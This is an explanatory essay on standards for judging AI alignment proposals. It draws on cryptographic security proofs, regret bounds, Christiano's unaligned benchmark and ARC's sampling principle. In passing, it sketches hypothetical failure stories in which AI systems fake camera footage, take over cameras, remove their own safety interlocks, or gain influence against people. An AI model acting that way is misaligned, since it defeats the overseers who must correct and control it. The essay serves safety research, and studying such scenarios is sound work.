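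The general way to find a collision is to hash different inputs until two outputs match. A set of 2^128 inputs contains about 2^255 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 2^256 chance of matching, so a match becomes likely after about 2^128 hashes. A machine that computed a billion billion hashes per second would need about ten trillion years to do that many.

It is therefore no use defining a collision-resistant function as one for which no efficient program prints a collision. Rogaway (2006), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, explains that people who call a function collision-resistant mean that nobody knows how to write such a program. *A footnote on collision-resistance* makes the same point about SHA-512 and adds that this meaning is tricky to express in mathematical notation.

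Anyone can check a proposed hash collision by hashing both inputs, and a random pair almost never matches, so a person who writes down a working program has shown that they know a collision. When the answer is a single bit that depends on a digit of pi, a person who writes down "always left" has an even chance of being right without knowing the digit. Whoever proposes a comparator for a one-bit answer must therefore also give a reason to believe that it works, such as a calculation of the digit.

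### Converting one attack into another

Rogaway's solution is to state security theorems differently. Suppose a protocol relies on a hash function H. A typical security theorem is that if an efficient attack on the protocol exists, then so does an efficient program for finding collisions in H. But such a program always exists, so the theorem would be true even of an insecure protocol. Rogaway asks instead for an explicit procedure that converts any attack on the protocol into a program that finds collisions. Anyone who knows an attack can then use it to find collisions, so the protocol is secure as long as nobody knows how to find them.

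One of Rogaway's examples is a scheme for signing long messages, in which the signer hashes the message and signs the hash. An attacker may request signatures on messages of their choice, and wins by producing a valid signature on a new message. The conversion works as follows:

1. Generate a pair of keys for the signature scheme, which makes it possible to sign anything.
2. Run the attack. Answer each request by signing the hash of the requested message, and keep a list of the messages and their hashes.
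3. When the attack produces a new message with a forged signature, hash that message.
4. If the hash is already on the list, print the new message and the listed message with the same hash. They form a collision.

If the hash is not on the list, the attack has forged a signature on a short string that nobody signed. A second conversion uses such forgeries to break the underlying signature scheme. Every successful forgery is of one kind or the other, so if the attack succeeds 60% of the time, the success rates of the two conversions add up to at least 60%. Neither conversion needs a stored collision or the attack's code, so both would work with an attack running inside a device that nobody can open.

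Rogaway's theorems refer to conversions "explicitly given in the proof", but he doesn't define the phrase. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, show that this leaves a loophole. A very long proof could go through every pair among the first 2^256 + 1 inputs. For each pair, the conversion to use if the two inputs collide would be a program that ignores the attack and prints them. One of these cases must apply, so the proof is valid, but it would be just as valid for a protocol with no security at all. Limiting the proof's length doesn't help, because there is also a short proof that names only the right pair, although nobody knows which pair that is.

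Stating the conversion in the theorem itself closes the loophole, since anyone who reads the theorem then has the conversion. Bernstein and Lange object that this makes theorems cumbersome and rules out some respectable proofs, such as one that constructs a different intermediate attack for each query the attacker makes.

A standard for comparators has the same loophole if "someone could write it down" only means that a suitable text exists, because the critic can then point to the text that contains the hard-coded algorithm. To close it, the critic must produce the comparator, or at least a procedure that people could follow to obtain it.

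### Hash functions with keys

The traditional solution is to define collision resistance for a large family of functions, each named by a *key*. Someone picks a key at random and publishes it, and a program counts as a collision finder only if it is likely to succeed with a random key. A stored collision for one key is usually useless for another, and if there are 2^128 keys, no program can store a collision for each. This resembles requiring one comparator to succeed across a set of worlds, except that each key gives a different mathematical problem instead of a different world.

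Similarly, if the sign in the pi example could show any position between 10^100 and 2 × 10^100, a program that stored one parity would be right only about half the time, and no program could store the answers for every position.

But people use particular hash functions, not random members of a family. Rogaway considers treating SHA-1, an older function, as a random choice by NIST, the US standards agency, with the function's 160-bit starting constant as the key. NIST never said it chose the constant at random, and the constant doesn't look random, since it begins 67452301 EFCDAB89 in hexadecimal. Rogaway also complains that a keyed definition is further from the codebreaker's simple goal of publishing a collision for the one function that NIST specified.

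A system that will only see one sign raises the same problem. Whoever judges the method has to invent the other positions, and the verdict depends on how many they invent. With a family of ten positions, a program could simply store ten bits.

### Attacks that are too expensive to find

Many cryptographers treated hash collisions as a special case. Bernstein and Lange showed that standard definitions of security for ciphers and signatures have a similar fault. Under these definitions, a system is secure if no attack within some limit on running time is likely to break it. The length of the attack's program is usually added to its running time, so a gigantic table counts toward the limit. But the definitions don't include the computation needed to find the attack.

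One of Bernstein and Lange's examples is P-256, an elliptic curve that NIST standardized for cryptography. The standard specifies a point P on the curve. Each user has a secret whole number k and publishes the point Q = kP. To break the system, an attacker must work out k from Q, and the usual attack takes about 2^128 additions of points. A faster attack uses a table prepared in advance:

1. Define a walk on the curve in which each step depends only on the current point, and end every walk at the first point whose coordinate ends in a certain number of zeros.
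2. Start about 2^85 walks at known multiples of P, keeping those about 2^85 steps long or longer. Store the end of each walk, along with the multiple of P that it equals.
3. To attack Q, start a new walk at a point calculated from P and Q. If it ever lands on a point from a stored walk, it follows that walk to the same end.
4. The table gives the end as a multiple of P, while the new walk gives it as a combination of P and Q. Comparing the two reveals k.

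The stored walks cover about 2^170 of the curve's roughly 2^256 points, so a new walk of about 2^85 steps has a considerable chance of meeting one. Once the table exists, the attack therefore takes about 2^86 additions. But preparing the table takes about 2^170, over four trillion times as many as the usual attack. Even if 2^40 targets shared the table, preparing it would take 2^130 additions per target, more than attacking each one separately. Bernstein and Lange stress that users have nothing to worry about. But a relative standard that ignored the computation needed to find comparators would still require a method to break P-256 in about 2^86 additions.

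Under the proposal, an attack A counts only if some program B prints it, with limits on the size of B and on the compute needed to run B and A. Without the size limit, B could contain a copy of A. Even a small B with unlimited compute could build the whole table, since the instructions for doing so are short.

Suppose we apply this test to comparators, limiting B to one megabyte and both running costs to 2^130 steps:

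| Comparator | Cost to run | How a small program could produce it | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual attack on P-256 | about 2^128 | print a short set of instructions | yes |
| Attack on P-256 with a table | about 2^86 | do about 2^170 steps of preparation | no |
| Stored SHA-256 collision | almost nothing | copy 514 bits from its own code | yes |
| Stored parity of the digit of pi | almost nothing | copy one bit from its own code | yes |

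The test excludes the enormous table but not the short stored answers, because a program B large enough to be useful has room for 514 bits, and certainly for one. Bernstein and Lange don't claim that their definition of collision resistance is meaningful for 512-bit outputs, but they think it works for outputs longer than about a megabyte. Counting preparation against an algorithm therefore doesn't help with the two buttons, where the critic has to justify a single stored bit.

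The size limit on B is also partly a guess about what people can write. Bernstein and Lange observe that groups of people have written operating systems several gigabytes in size. But they think a small program might be able to simulate a world in which intelligent life evolves, then set its inhabitants to work on an attack. If so, even a strict size limit would allow any attack that such a simulation could find with an acceptable amount of computation.

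### Counting such attacks consistently

In *Another look at non-uniformity* (2013), Koblitz and Menezes argue against basing claims about practical security on the non-uniform model, which allows attacks with built-in advice. Their dispute with other cryptographers concerned HMAC, a common method of authenticating messages with a hash function. In 2006, Mihir Bellare published a proof that HMAC is secure if its inner function is hard to distinguish from a random one. The proof converts an attack on HMAC into an attack on the inner function. One step builds into the new attack the two messages most likely to collide under a random key. These messages exist, but there is no feasible way to find them.

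In *Non-uniformity*, Koblitz (2012) gives his side of what followed. He and Menezes called the step a flaw. Bellare replied that concrete security estimates are inherently non-uniform, and another cryptographer, Yehuda Lindell, said the proof was standard.

Koblitz and Menezes then allowed attacks with built-in advice in the rest of the argument too. Bellare had estimated that his theorem justified using HMAC with SHA-1 for up to about 2^60 queries. He assumed that the best attack on the inner function was to try keys one by one, which beats guessing by only about 2^−160. An attack could instead ask for the output on one fixed message and check whether a chosen set of its bits contains an odd number of ones. Even with a random function, one result would typically occur for about 2^80 more of the 2^160 keys than the other. An attack with the most lopsided message and set of bits built in therefore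 beats guessing by at least about 2^−80.

Koblitz compares this to a monkey that picks football winners at random and is judged by its best season. If the new attack is allowed, Bellare's theorem gives no security guarantee for HMAC with SHA-1 after about 2^28 queries.

The same standard should apply to comparators and alignment methods. If a critic can use a comparator merely because it exists, a designer can reply that a perfect method also exists, namely the hard-coded algorithm for the actual world, but neither claim helps anyone build a safe system.

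### A lookup table for the best outcome

A 2024 argument in an online discussion used almost exactly this reply. Its author wanted to refute the claim that an aligned superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans that nevertheless does what they want, is impossible even in principle. In outline, the argument was:

1. Any superintelligence would be a computational process, which a finite circuit of simple logic gates could carry out.
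2. People could bring about only finitely many states of the world by following instructions of bounded length, so at least one of these states is the best.
3. Some series of outputs leads to that state. A lookup table can store those outputs, and a finite circuit can implement the table.
4. Therefore an aligned superintelligence is possible.

The table is a hard-coded algorithm for the actual world. The author presented the argument as a proof without an explicit construction, and did not say what the table contains or how anyone could find out.

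A commenter objected to the last step. Even if every superintelligence is a circuit, it doesn't follow that every circuit is a superintelligence, and nobody had shown that this table was one. The author replied that any process that achieves the best possible outcome counts as a superintelligence. The commenter answered that skeptics mean a system more intelligent than any human, and suspect that such a system cannot lead to good outcomes. Skeptics could accept that the table exists and still say that the best futures contain no superintelligence.

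I think the commenter is right only about this version of the argument, because a better one also came up in the discussion. A system that outperforms people at everything should also outperform them at holding back, so it should be able to avoid making things worse. This argument is informal and sets a low bar for alignment, but it is about the highly capable systems that worry skeptics.

Even a sound proof of this kind would show only that the goal is achievable. That would answer someone who thinks alignment research is hopeless, but a designer still wouldn't know which program to run. A table of just 1,000 yes-or-no outputs has 2^1000 possible versions, or about 10^301, and the proof shows only that at least one is good. If such tables count as comparators, the relative standard collapses again.

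Searching for the right table requires a reliable way to recognize it. One participant proposed building a system that would predict how people would judge each possible state of the world, allow cautiously for its own uncertainty, and pick the best state. The reply was that such a search is dangerous. Choosing the best of 20 local childminders by a score for quality and cost is probably fine, but if you search every possible arrangement of matter in an eight-cubic-meter space for the highest-scoring childminder, the winner may score well only because of an error in the scoring.

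### Whose knowledge counts

If a comparator counts only when someone can identify it, the standard changes as people learn more. In 2005, Xiaoyun Wang's work showed how to find collisions in MD5, another hash function. A system asked to print such a collision could have been excused for failing in 2000, but the same system could not have been excused in 2010. This seems reasonable, since a designer in 2000 had no way to do better. To keep the standard fixed, the judges can choose a date and use only what people knew then.

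Deciding whose knowledge counts is harder. In the earlier example, a sign shows a 600-digit product of two primes, and the safe button depends on the last digit of the smaller prime. If the critic chose the primes and then multiplied them, the critic can write down the program that presses the safe button and prove that it works, while the designer can do neither. Bernstein and Lange describe a manufacturer with the same advantage, who alters a hash function so that two random gigabyte-long strings have the same output.

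The justification for a comparator must rely only on what the designer could have known before the critic chose the world. Otherwise, the critic could again use an algorithm with the answer hard-coded. In right-dark, nobody can justify "always right" in this way, so failing there doesn't count against "follow the light, otherwise left". In right-lit, people who have tested the light can justify following it, so "always left" fails. A critic can't change this verdict merely by imagining a world where the light is misleading, but people may still disagree about how much testing is enough.

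Rogaway's approach avoids naming anyone or fixing a date. The designer can state an explicit conversion from any justified comparator to a solution of some other problem. For the sign about pi, the conversion is to run the comparator and answer "even" if it presses left and "odd" if it presses right. Anyone who can prove that a particular program presses the safe button can therefore also determine the digit's parity. This remains true even if someone computes the digit tomorrow. People would then need to update their separate belief that nobody knows the digit, but the conversion would stay the same.

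Such a conversion is useful even if someone eventually solves the other problem. Rogaway's example is a signature scheme for which any known forgery method would yield a way to factor huge numbers. If nobody learns to factor them for 100 years, the scheme resists forgery for those 100 years.

The conversion does not show that the other problem is hard. Bernstein and Lange make this criticism of Rogaway's approach, which relates ignorance of collisions to ignorance of attacks but never defines what it means for SHA-512 to be collision-resistant. A designer who used the conversion would still have to argue that nobody could have solved the other problem.

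Useful conversions may also be hard to find. If the system had to type in the smaller prime factor of the 600-digit number, a successful comparator would reveal the factor. But a comparator that only presses the safe button reveals just whether that prime ends in 1 or 3, which gives no obvious way to recover the whole prime. Realistic alignment failures are even harder to convert, because a program that avoids deceiving people in one situation doesn't have to solve any problem that experts already agree is out of reach.

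## Naming the comparators in advance

If the designer and the critic agree on an explicit list of comparators before the critic chooses a world, they can avoid arguing about what someone could have known. The relative standard stays the same, with B as the agreed list. A critic who picks right-dark then can't add "always right" as a comparator just because it works there.

A list of comparators agreed in advance can still be too demanding, even if it is short and explicit. If the list contains only "always left" and "always right", no method can match both on a single choice without knowing which direction is better. But if the same kind of choice comes up many times, one algorithm can come close to matching every entry on such a list.

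### The Hedge algorithm

In *prediction with expert advice*, a learner makes one choice in each of T rounds, with help from N algorithms called experts. *Learning and Collusion in Multi-unit Auctions* (2023) describes a version in which the learner assigns a probability to each expert and then sees every expert's loss for that round. Let each loss lie between 0 and 1. The learner's regret is its total expected loss minus the total loss of the expert that did best over all T rounds.

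The Hedge algorithm keeps a weight for each expert. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives these steps:

1. Start every expert with a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follow its advice.
3. Multiply each expert's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is that expert's loss in the round and η is a positive number called the learning rate. Then return to step 2.

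When η = 0.047, each mistake with a loss of 1 reduces an expert's weight by about 5%. An expert that has made 100 more such mistakes than another has less than 1% of the other's weight, so Hedge rarely follows it.

Hedge's regret is at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8, whatever the losses are. The proof follows the total weight of all the experts:

1. The total starts at N. If the best expert's total loss is L, its own weight ends at e^(−ηL), so the total ends at or above that.
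2. In each round, the total shrinks by a factor equal to the weighted average of e^(−ηℓ). A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, shows that this factor is at most e^(−ηh + η²/8), where h is Hedge's expected loss in the round.
3. Let H be Hedge's total expected loss. Multiplying the factors for all T rounds gives e^(−ηL) ≤ N × e^(−ηH + η²T/8).
4. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives H − L ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

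The best choice of η is √((8 ln N)/T), which gives a bound of √((T ln N)/2). *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) credits this result to a 2006 work by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi. For 16 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 118, or roughly 0.012 per round.

This is a worst-case guarantee that needs no probabilities over worlds. Hedge only has to match the experts to within the regret bound, so they can be as crude as "always pull arm 1", which Lai and Robbins had to exclude.

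### Every sequence as an expert

Suppose that each round offers two options, one with a loss of 0 and the other with a loss of 1. There are 2^T possible sequences of choices. If each sequence is an expert, ln N is T ln 2, and the bound becomes about 0.59T. Tossing a coin in every round gives an average total loss of only T/2, so the bound guarantees nothing useful.

No other learner would do much better. If fair coin tosses decide which option is right, every learner will be wrong in half the rounds on average, while one of the 2^T experts is right every time. That expert is a hard-coded algorithm that was on the list from the start, so the critic did not have to add it after choosing the world. Fixing the list in advance therefore prevents collapse only if the list is also small enough.

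For the bound to guarantee regret below r per round over T rounds, the number of experts N must be small enough that ln N is at most 2r²T. With r = 0.05 and 10,000 rounds, ln N can be up to 50, which allows about 5 × 10^21 experts. That is only enough to include every possible setting of 72 of the 10,000 binary choices.

A longer list weakens the guarantee less if the experts start with unequal weights. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) gives a bound in which an expert with a starting share w of the total weight contributes ln(1/w) instead of ln N. Suppose the original 16 experts share half the weight and the 2^10,000 sequences share the other half. With a suitable learning rate, the regret bound against the 16 rises only from 118 to about 132, but the bound against the individual sequences is still useless. As with Levin's search, a hard-coded comparator can be on the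 list, but the guarantee lets the method do so much worse than that comparator that including it has no effect.

### Why Hedge needs recoverable mistakes

Hedge requires a loss value for every expert's advice, including advice it did not follow. Some variants work with less feedback, but they still need some accurate record of losses. In Christiano's camera story, the people rating a faked video would record a low loss for the plan that produced it.

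The learner's past choices also must not affect later losses. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) makes this explicit by treating the losses as a fixed table, with one entry for each expert in each round. The example with two doors doesn't fit such a table because the agent can never go back. Once it walks through the wrong door, it can't get the rewards that the expert recommending the other door would have earned from the start, even if it follows that expert from then on. If we instead score each expert's advice from the agent's current position, both experts do equally badly in every later round, so the agent's regret is tiny even though it has lost nearly everything.

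The bound is also weak when there are few rounds. For 16 experts and one round, it is about 1.18, but the loss from any choice is at most 1. Even with 10,000 rounds, a regret of 118 would not be reassuring if each unit of loss were a catastrophe. A designer who worries about a single irreversible choice therefore needs a different kind of benchmark.

### The unaligned benchmark

Christiano names a single comparator, an *unaligned benchmark*, which is a specific way of training a powerful AI system without solving alignment. One version is the method from his first failure story, which relies on people's ratings of predicted videos. He expects a very capable system of this kind to be dangerous. He compares proposals with it because the further a safe alternative falls behind, the more pressure developers will feel to use the unsafe one.

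In *My research methodology*, a proposal fails if there is a plausible story in which it is either egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive. Write C(a, w) for how capable method a is in world w, and u for the benchmark. Leaving aside how much extra cost is acceptable, a proposal must meet two conditions:

- For all plausible w: C(a, w) is at least about C(u, w).
- For all plausible w: a is not egregiously misaligned in w.

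Only the condition on capability compares the method with something else. The method has to be competitive only with a system that developers could train, so a critic can't call it uncompetitive because a hard-coded algorithm, such as a lookup table, would have produced a better outcome.

The safety condition is still an absolute standard. Christiano doesn't use the benchmark to excuse safety failures, and if a proposal only had to be as safe as the benchmark, the benchmark itself would pass. Shah's objection that every designer overlooks some circumstance therefore applies to this condition as much as before.

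Meeting both conditions at once can be hard. Christiano considers a family of methods in which AI assistants help people evaluate plans. Suppose the main system has learned a model of the physical world that also predicts events off camera, such as what code is running on some computer. These predictions are valuable and irreplaceable, but the process that found the model was too complex to split into pieces the assistants could check. Developers who refuse to use the model are no longer competitive. If they use it, the system may find a plan in which computers outside their view take over the cameras.

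Sometimes no method can meet both conditions, even though each can be met on its own. Let the benchmark in the button example be "follow the light, otherwise left", and suppose the system may again choose to press nothing. The benchmark succeeds in left-dark, so a competitive method must press the left button there. But a safe method must not press it in right-dark, which looks the same to the system. Changing the benchmark to "follow the light, otherwise press nothing" solves this, because that rule is safe in all four worlds and so meets both conditions.

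Naming a benchmark also lets researchers measure how many more resources an aligned method needs than an unaligned one. Christiano points out that it matters a great deal whether the ratio is 1.01 or 101. Comparing the method with every possible algorithm would not produce such a ratio.

### Random sampling as the rival

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) names a different comparator, random sampling, for the narrower task of estimating a neural network's average output over random inputs. If the output is 1 when an AI system does something catastrophic and 0 otherwise, this average is the probability of catastrophe. Sampling is the obvious method: run the network on N random inputs and average the results. Its expected squared error is V/N, where V is the variance of the output.

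ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that analyzing a network can work at least as well as sampling. For every architecture and every degree of precision, there should be a "mechanistic" estimator that uses about as much computation as sampling and has no greater average error over random networks with that architecture. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how analysis might do better. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to detect it. Someone who knew about the three events could estimate each probability separately with about a million runs and multiply the results.

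The principle compares an estimator with sampling, so the estimator does not have to match a program that has the correct average for one network written into it. The principle also averages the error over networks, so an estimator cannot pass by storing such an answer itself. If there are a million equally likely networks, storing the answer for one removes the error for only that one.

ARC found the second problem in its first version of the principle. Under that version, every network has a short explanation that lets the estimator match sampling. But the explanation could contain the correct average, and the estimator could copy it. This is the same order of quantifiers that allows the hard-coded algorithm, with the network in place of the world.

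In the corrected version, the network takes a second input, called the context, and the task is to find the average output in a random context. The explanation may depend on the network but not on the context, and its length can be at most proportional to the number of network parameters. A 100-bit context has about 1.3 × 10^30 possible values, far too many for the explanation to store an answer for each.

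The word "mechanistic" is also essential, because without it sampling would match itself and the principle would be trivial. ARC admits that it has no clear definition. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator doesn't rely on unexamined behavior resembling examined behavior. Suppose its only information about a network's structure is an argument that the average output should be 0, and it then checks 100 n-bit inputs and gets an output of 1 on each. It should estimate the average as 100/2^n, counting only the inputs it has checked, whereas a sampling estimate would be 1. The rival is precise, but people could still disagree about whether a given estimator is mechanistic.

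### Results for random networks

ARC's most developed result concerns multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and applies a fixed function to each result. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from the known distribution of the inputs and approximate how each layer changes it. They describe each distribution by its *cumulants*, which include the means, covariances and higher-order measures of how far it departs from a bell curve. Tracking more orders takes longer but gives a more accurate estimate.

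For a network with n units in each layer, one run takes about n² steps, so sampling takes about n²/ε² steps to reach a mean squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm needs only about n/ε² steps if the required error is small enough. The theorem holds for networks with a fixed number of very wide layers and polynomial functions between them, with the error averaged over random weights.

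They also tested networks with 256 units per layer and an activation function that replaces negative values with zero. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four layers, the factor was about 10 to 100. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling when tracking cumulants up to the fourth order. The algorithm also often takes longer than sampling on real hardware, which ARC attributes to a lack of optimization.

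The choice of comparator influenced the algorithm's design. ARC had proposed the general technique in 2022, but its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that ARC discovered some essential details only after making sampling the target. One was to separate cumulants that involve the same unit more than once from the others, because they are much larger. When Wu and colleagues removed these refinements, the error no longer fell as the networks became wider, so the algorithm could not keep up with sampling.

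ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers other random problems, such as counting the ways to satisfy a random logical formula. Its methods roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, in every case but one. They are further behind on the permanent, a matrix quantity similar to the determinant.

### Networks that someone has trained

None of these results covers a trained network, let alone one that an adversary has chosen. ARC does have a worst-case version of the principle, the one with explanations and contexts, which applies to every setting of the network's parameters. It doesn't extend to accuracy in every context, which ARC calls "too much to ask for", because a context could encode an arbitrary program, and the explanation can't describe a program that depends on the context.

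This version implies only that a good explanation exists, which is of little use if nobody can find it. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code beyond how its outputs depend on its inputs. A network scrambled this way might have a short explanation that nobody could recover from the finished weights.

ARC therefore has another version, called "train and explain". For every training algorithm, it requires an explaining algorithm that is given the same random choices and takes at most a constant factor longer. The explainer can record structure as training creates it, so it doesn't have to recover it later. This version averages the error over training runs as well as contexts. If the explainer takes as long as training does, the total computation doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

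The estimator does not have to check the explanation. ARC gives the example of a training algorithm that tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output happens to be unusually high. The explainer can report that the average is high, but there may be no short proof of it. In ARC's formulation, requiring the estimator to verify such claims would multiply its running time by the length of the network's description. ARC doesn't expect that to be feasible in practice.

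In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives less than even odds that explaining a network is not much harder than training it. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He also thinks that if the approach fails, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, because the bet is specific and falsifiable.

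### A weak rival

Anyone who writes a list of comparators can make the standard easier to meet by leaving out the good ones. If "always left" is the only comparator for the buttons, the critic could reasonably ask why "follow the light, otherwise left" is not on the list.

Sampling and the unaligned benchmark are good comparators because people would use them if the new method did not exist. A method that can't match them has a practical disadvantage, whatever other algorithms might do. But this doesn't show that matching them is enough.

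Sampling is a particularly weak comparator when catastrophes are rare. If a catastrophe has probability p, an estimator that always answers zero, as if catastrophe were impossible, has a squared error of p², while N samples give an expected squared error of about p/N. Always answering zero is therefore more accurate than sampling when p is below about 1/N. With 5,695 samples, the number in one of Wu and colleagues' comparisons, and a probability of one in a million, sampling's expected squared error is about 176 times that of always answering zero.

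ARC's principle excludes this estimator by requiring a match at every degree of precision. With ten million samples, sampling would have about a tenth of the squared error of always answering zero. But that comparison doesn't help someone who can run only a few thousand samples. For them, the accuracy of the estimate matters, and Wu and colleagues' algorithm did well on that measure. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it had a relative error below 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than 1/5,695, again for random networks.

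A comparator stronger than ordinary random sampling can still be a specific algorithm. Wu and colleagues also tested quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random sampling. It improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of about 1 to 10, much less than their own algorithm did on the networks with two or four hidden layers.

Christiano states a bolder conjecture, that for all problems mechanistic estimates improve faster than "the best empirical method". This is a harder test than matching random sampling, but the comparator is no longer a specific algorithm. If the best method can differ for each network, it could ignore its samples and print a stored answer. Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic procedure can match any estimation procedure if it is given the training history or selection process of any parameters involved. That condition might deal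 with a stored answer, since the mechanistic procedure would also be given the process that selected it. But until someone specifies what counts as a parameter and as its history, the conjecture is harder to test than a comparison with random sampling.

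## Stating assumptions in place of a comparison

A designer could also leave out comparators altogether and say in which worlds the method has to work. If A is the set of those worlds, the standard becomes:

For all w in A: S(a, w).

Stating assumptions keeps the absolute standard but applies it to fewer worlds. The standard no longer depends on what other algorithms could do, so a critic can't object by pointing to a hard-coded one.

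In the button example, a designer might assume that there is always an accurate light. The method must then succeed in left-lit and right-lit, and two of the eight fixed rules do: "follow the light, otherwise left" and "follow the light, otherwise right". The look-alike sets gave the same verdicts, but applying this standard doesn't require checking whether any algorithm succeeds across a set of worlds. Both standards allow any behavior in the dark. However, anyone who reads the assumption knows not to use the system in the dark, and can check for a light first or install one.

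The two standards give different results if the designer forgets that a light can be wrong and a critic adds worlds where it is. Under the standard that uses look-alike sets, every failure is then excused, so even a careless method passes. Under the standard that uses stated assumptions, no rule passes if the designer has assumed only that there is a light, because the same light marks the safe button in one world and the disastrous one in another. The designer then has to state the assumption that the light is accurate, which people can test.

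### Christiano's use of assumptions

Christiano adds assumptions to rule out some failure stories only at a late stage, when he can't think of a new algorithm and has examined the stories in more detail. In *My research methodology*, he recommends stating these assumptions openly and explaining why egregious misalignment is excusable in a story that is unrealistic.

If he still has no new algorithm, he tries to combine the failure stories into a general account of why alignment might be impossible. He calls this a second kind of "victory condition", partly because it could show which empirical assumptions any working method would need. For the dark buttons, the account is that every method needs a clue, so the designer has to assume there is one.

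Christiano's example of an added assumption is the *strategy-stealing assumption*, from his 2019 post of the same name. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI system could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. Suppose unaligned systems control 1% of the world's resources, and people with aligned systems control the rest. If the assumption holds, the unaligned systems can't turn their 1% into control of everything, because each 1% that people control can gain about as much influence. Designers can then set aside scenarios in which a small unaligned group wins by a strategy that nobody else can copy.

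In the comments, Wei Dai, who also writes about alignment, asked whether this was an assumption or a goal, since people would have to work to make it true. Christiano replied that he meant it as an assumption to use in an argument, such as an argument that a certain AI system would lead to an acceptable outcome. Wei Dai answered that this conclusion seemed to require also assuming that gaining influence would lead to an acceptable outcome. He thought that people in the discussion, including himself, were switching between the weaker and stronger versions of the assumption. Only the stronger version rules out a failure story in which people keep their share of influence and then waste it.

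The narrow version may also be false. Wei Dai argued that people might not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Another critic pointed out that people coordinate badly, follow laws and customs that an unaligned system could ignore, and may have to make their own AI systems less powerful to keep them safe. Christiano worried that some people would hand their resources to an unaligned system because they thought at the time that it was a good idea.

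### Assuming that an error is unlikely

A commenter under *My research methodology* thought alignment researchers were far too reluctant to add assumptions. The commenter traced this partly to machine learning, where the default is to assume nothing about the function a system has to learn. For an agent, that function describes how its environment behaves, so a designer who follows the default can't even assume that a powerful oversight body exists.

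The commenter had designed an agent with three safety interlocks, which limit its intelligence in specific ways to make it easier to oversee. Suppose such an agent makes paperclips and chooses plans by predicting what its cameras will show. In one failure scenario, the agent considers a plan that would alter its computer and remove the interlocks. It wrongly predicts that the computer will remain untouched and that the plan will produce more paperclips than any other, so it carries the plan out. The commenter assumed that such an error is possible but very unlikely, and suggested supporting this assumption with simulations and experiments on trained models.

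A critic who counts failures "however improbable" wouldn't accept this assumption, and even a critic who cares about probabilities should ask how many plans the agent compares. Suppose the agent mistakenly rates one harmful plan in a billion above every honest plan. Experiments on a million harmful plans would probably find no errors. But if the agent compares a trillion harmful plans, it will rate about a thousand of them above every honest plan and choose one of those.

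*Worst case thinking in ai alignment*, by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, distinguishes between an AI system that is optimizing against its developers and a training process that isn't. If a system is optimizing against its developers, it isn't reassuring that only a small share of its possible actions would be devastating, because the system will search for those actions. Training doesn't search for dangerous models, so it matters how common they are. If half of the models that training might find were aligned, developers would have an even chance of getting an aligned one. In the paperclip example, training doesn't favor dangerous errors, but the search for the best-looking plan does, even though the agent has no wish to deceive anyone. Evidence that errors are rare is therefore much weaker support for the assumption than it first appears.

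Shlegeris also describes pessimistic assumptions that people make for the sake of generality. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. Usually nobody does, but a method that works under this assumption also works in easier cases. If such an assumption makes a problem impossible, designers can relax it and lose only some generality. They can't relax an assumption they made because they expect a real adversary, since the adversary will still be there.

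A commenter on the post, whose doctoral thesis was about worst-case assumptions, expected most such assumptions to make the problem "entirely impossible". For example, the commenter thought that the techniques then available could not make language models fully robust to adversarial inputs, and that even a fairly restricted adversary would be too strong if the models also had to stay accurate. The commenter was more optimistic about assumptions based on experiments, and thought that many of them would continue to hold all the way to artificial general intelligence.

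If that is right, designers need to add assumptions to make any progress, but they can easily add bad ones. Another comment in the discussion described the commenter's own paper, which made a few statistical assumptions and assumed the worst about everything else. The statistical assumptions turned out to be unreasonable, and the method was "way too brittle in practice".

### Convenient assumptions

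A designer can also choose assumptions that rule out the cases where a method fails. The designer of "always left" could assume that the left button is always safe. In general, any method passes if A contains only the worlds where it succeeds, just as any method passes if it is compared only with itself.

| Assumption | Worlds where the method must succeed | Fixed rules that pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | all four | 0 of 8 |
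| There is always a light | left-lit and right-lit | 2 of 8 |
| The left button is always safe | left-dark and left-lit | 2 of 8 |
| There is a light, or the left button is safe | all except right-dark | 1 of 8 |
| The method succeeds | depends on the method | 8 of 8 |

Researchers in *reactive synthesis*, the automatic construction of programs from formal requirements, have looked for ways to exclude such assumptions. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) considers a requirement that a program can meet only if a certain input eventually switches on. The program can't control that input, so the designer has to assume it will switch on. The paper looks for assumptions that are as weak as possible while still allowing some program to succeed.

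This condition excludes "the left button is always safe", because "there is a light, or the left button is safe" is weaker and "follow the light, otherwise left" succeeds under it. For the same reason, the condition also excludes "there is always a light", the most sensible assumption in the table. Only two assumptions are as weak as possible. Both include the two lit worlds, and each adds one of the dark worlds. There is no reason to prefer either, yet the rule that guesses left in the dark fails under one of them, and the rule that guesses right fails under the other.

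*Synthesizing Approximate Implementations for Unrealizable Specifications* (2020) considers input sequences that eventually repeat forever, and limits the combined length of the opening part and the repeating part. Tailoring this single number to a particular failure would be harder than writing a special exception, but a designer could still set it just below the length at which the method first fails.

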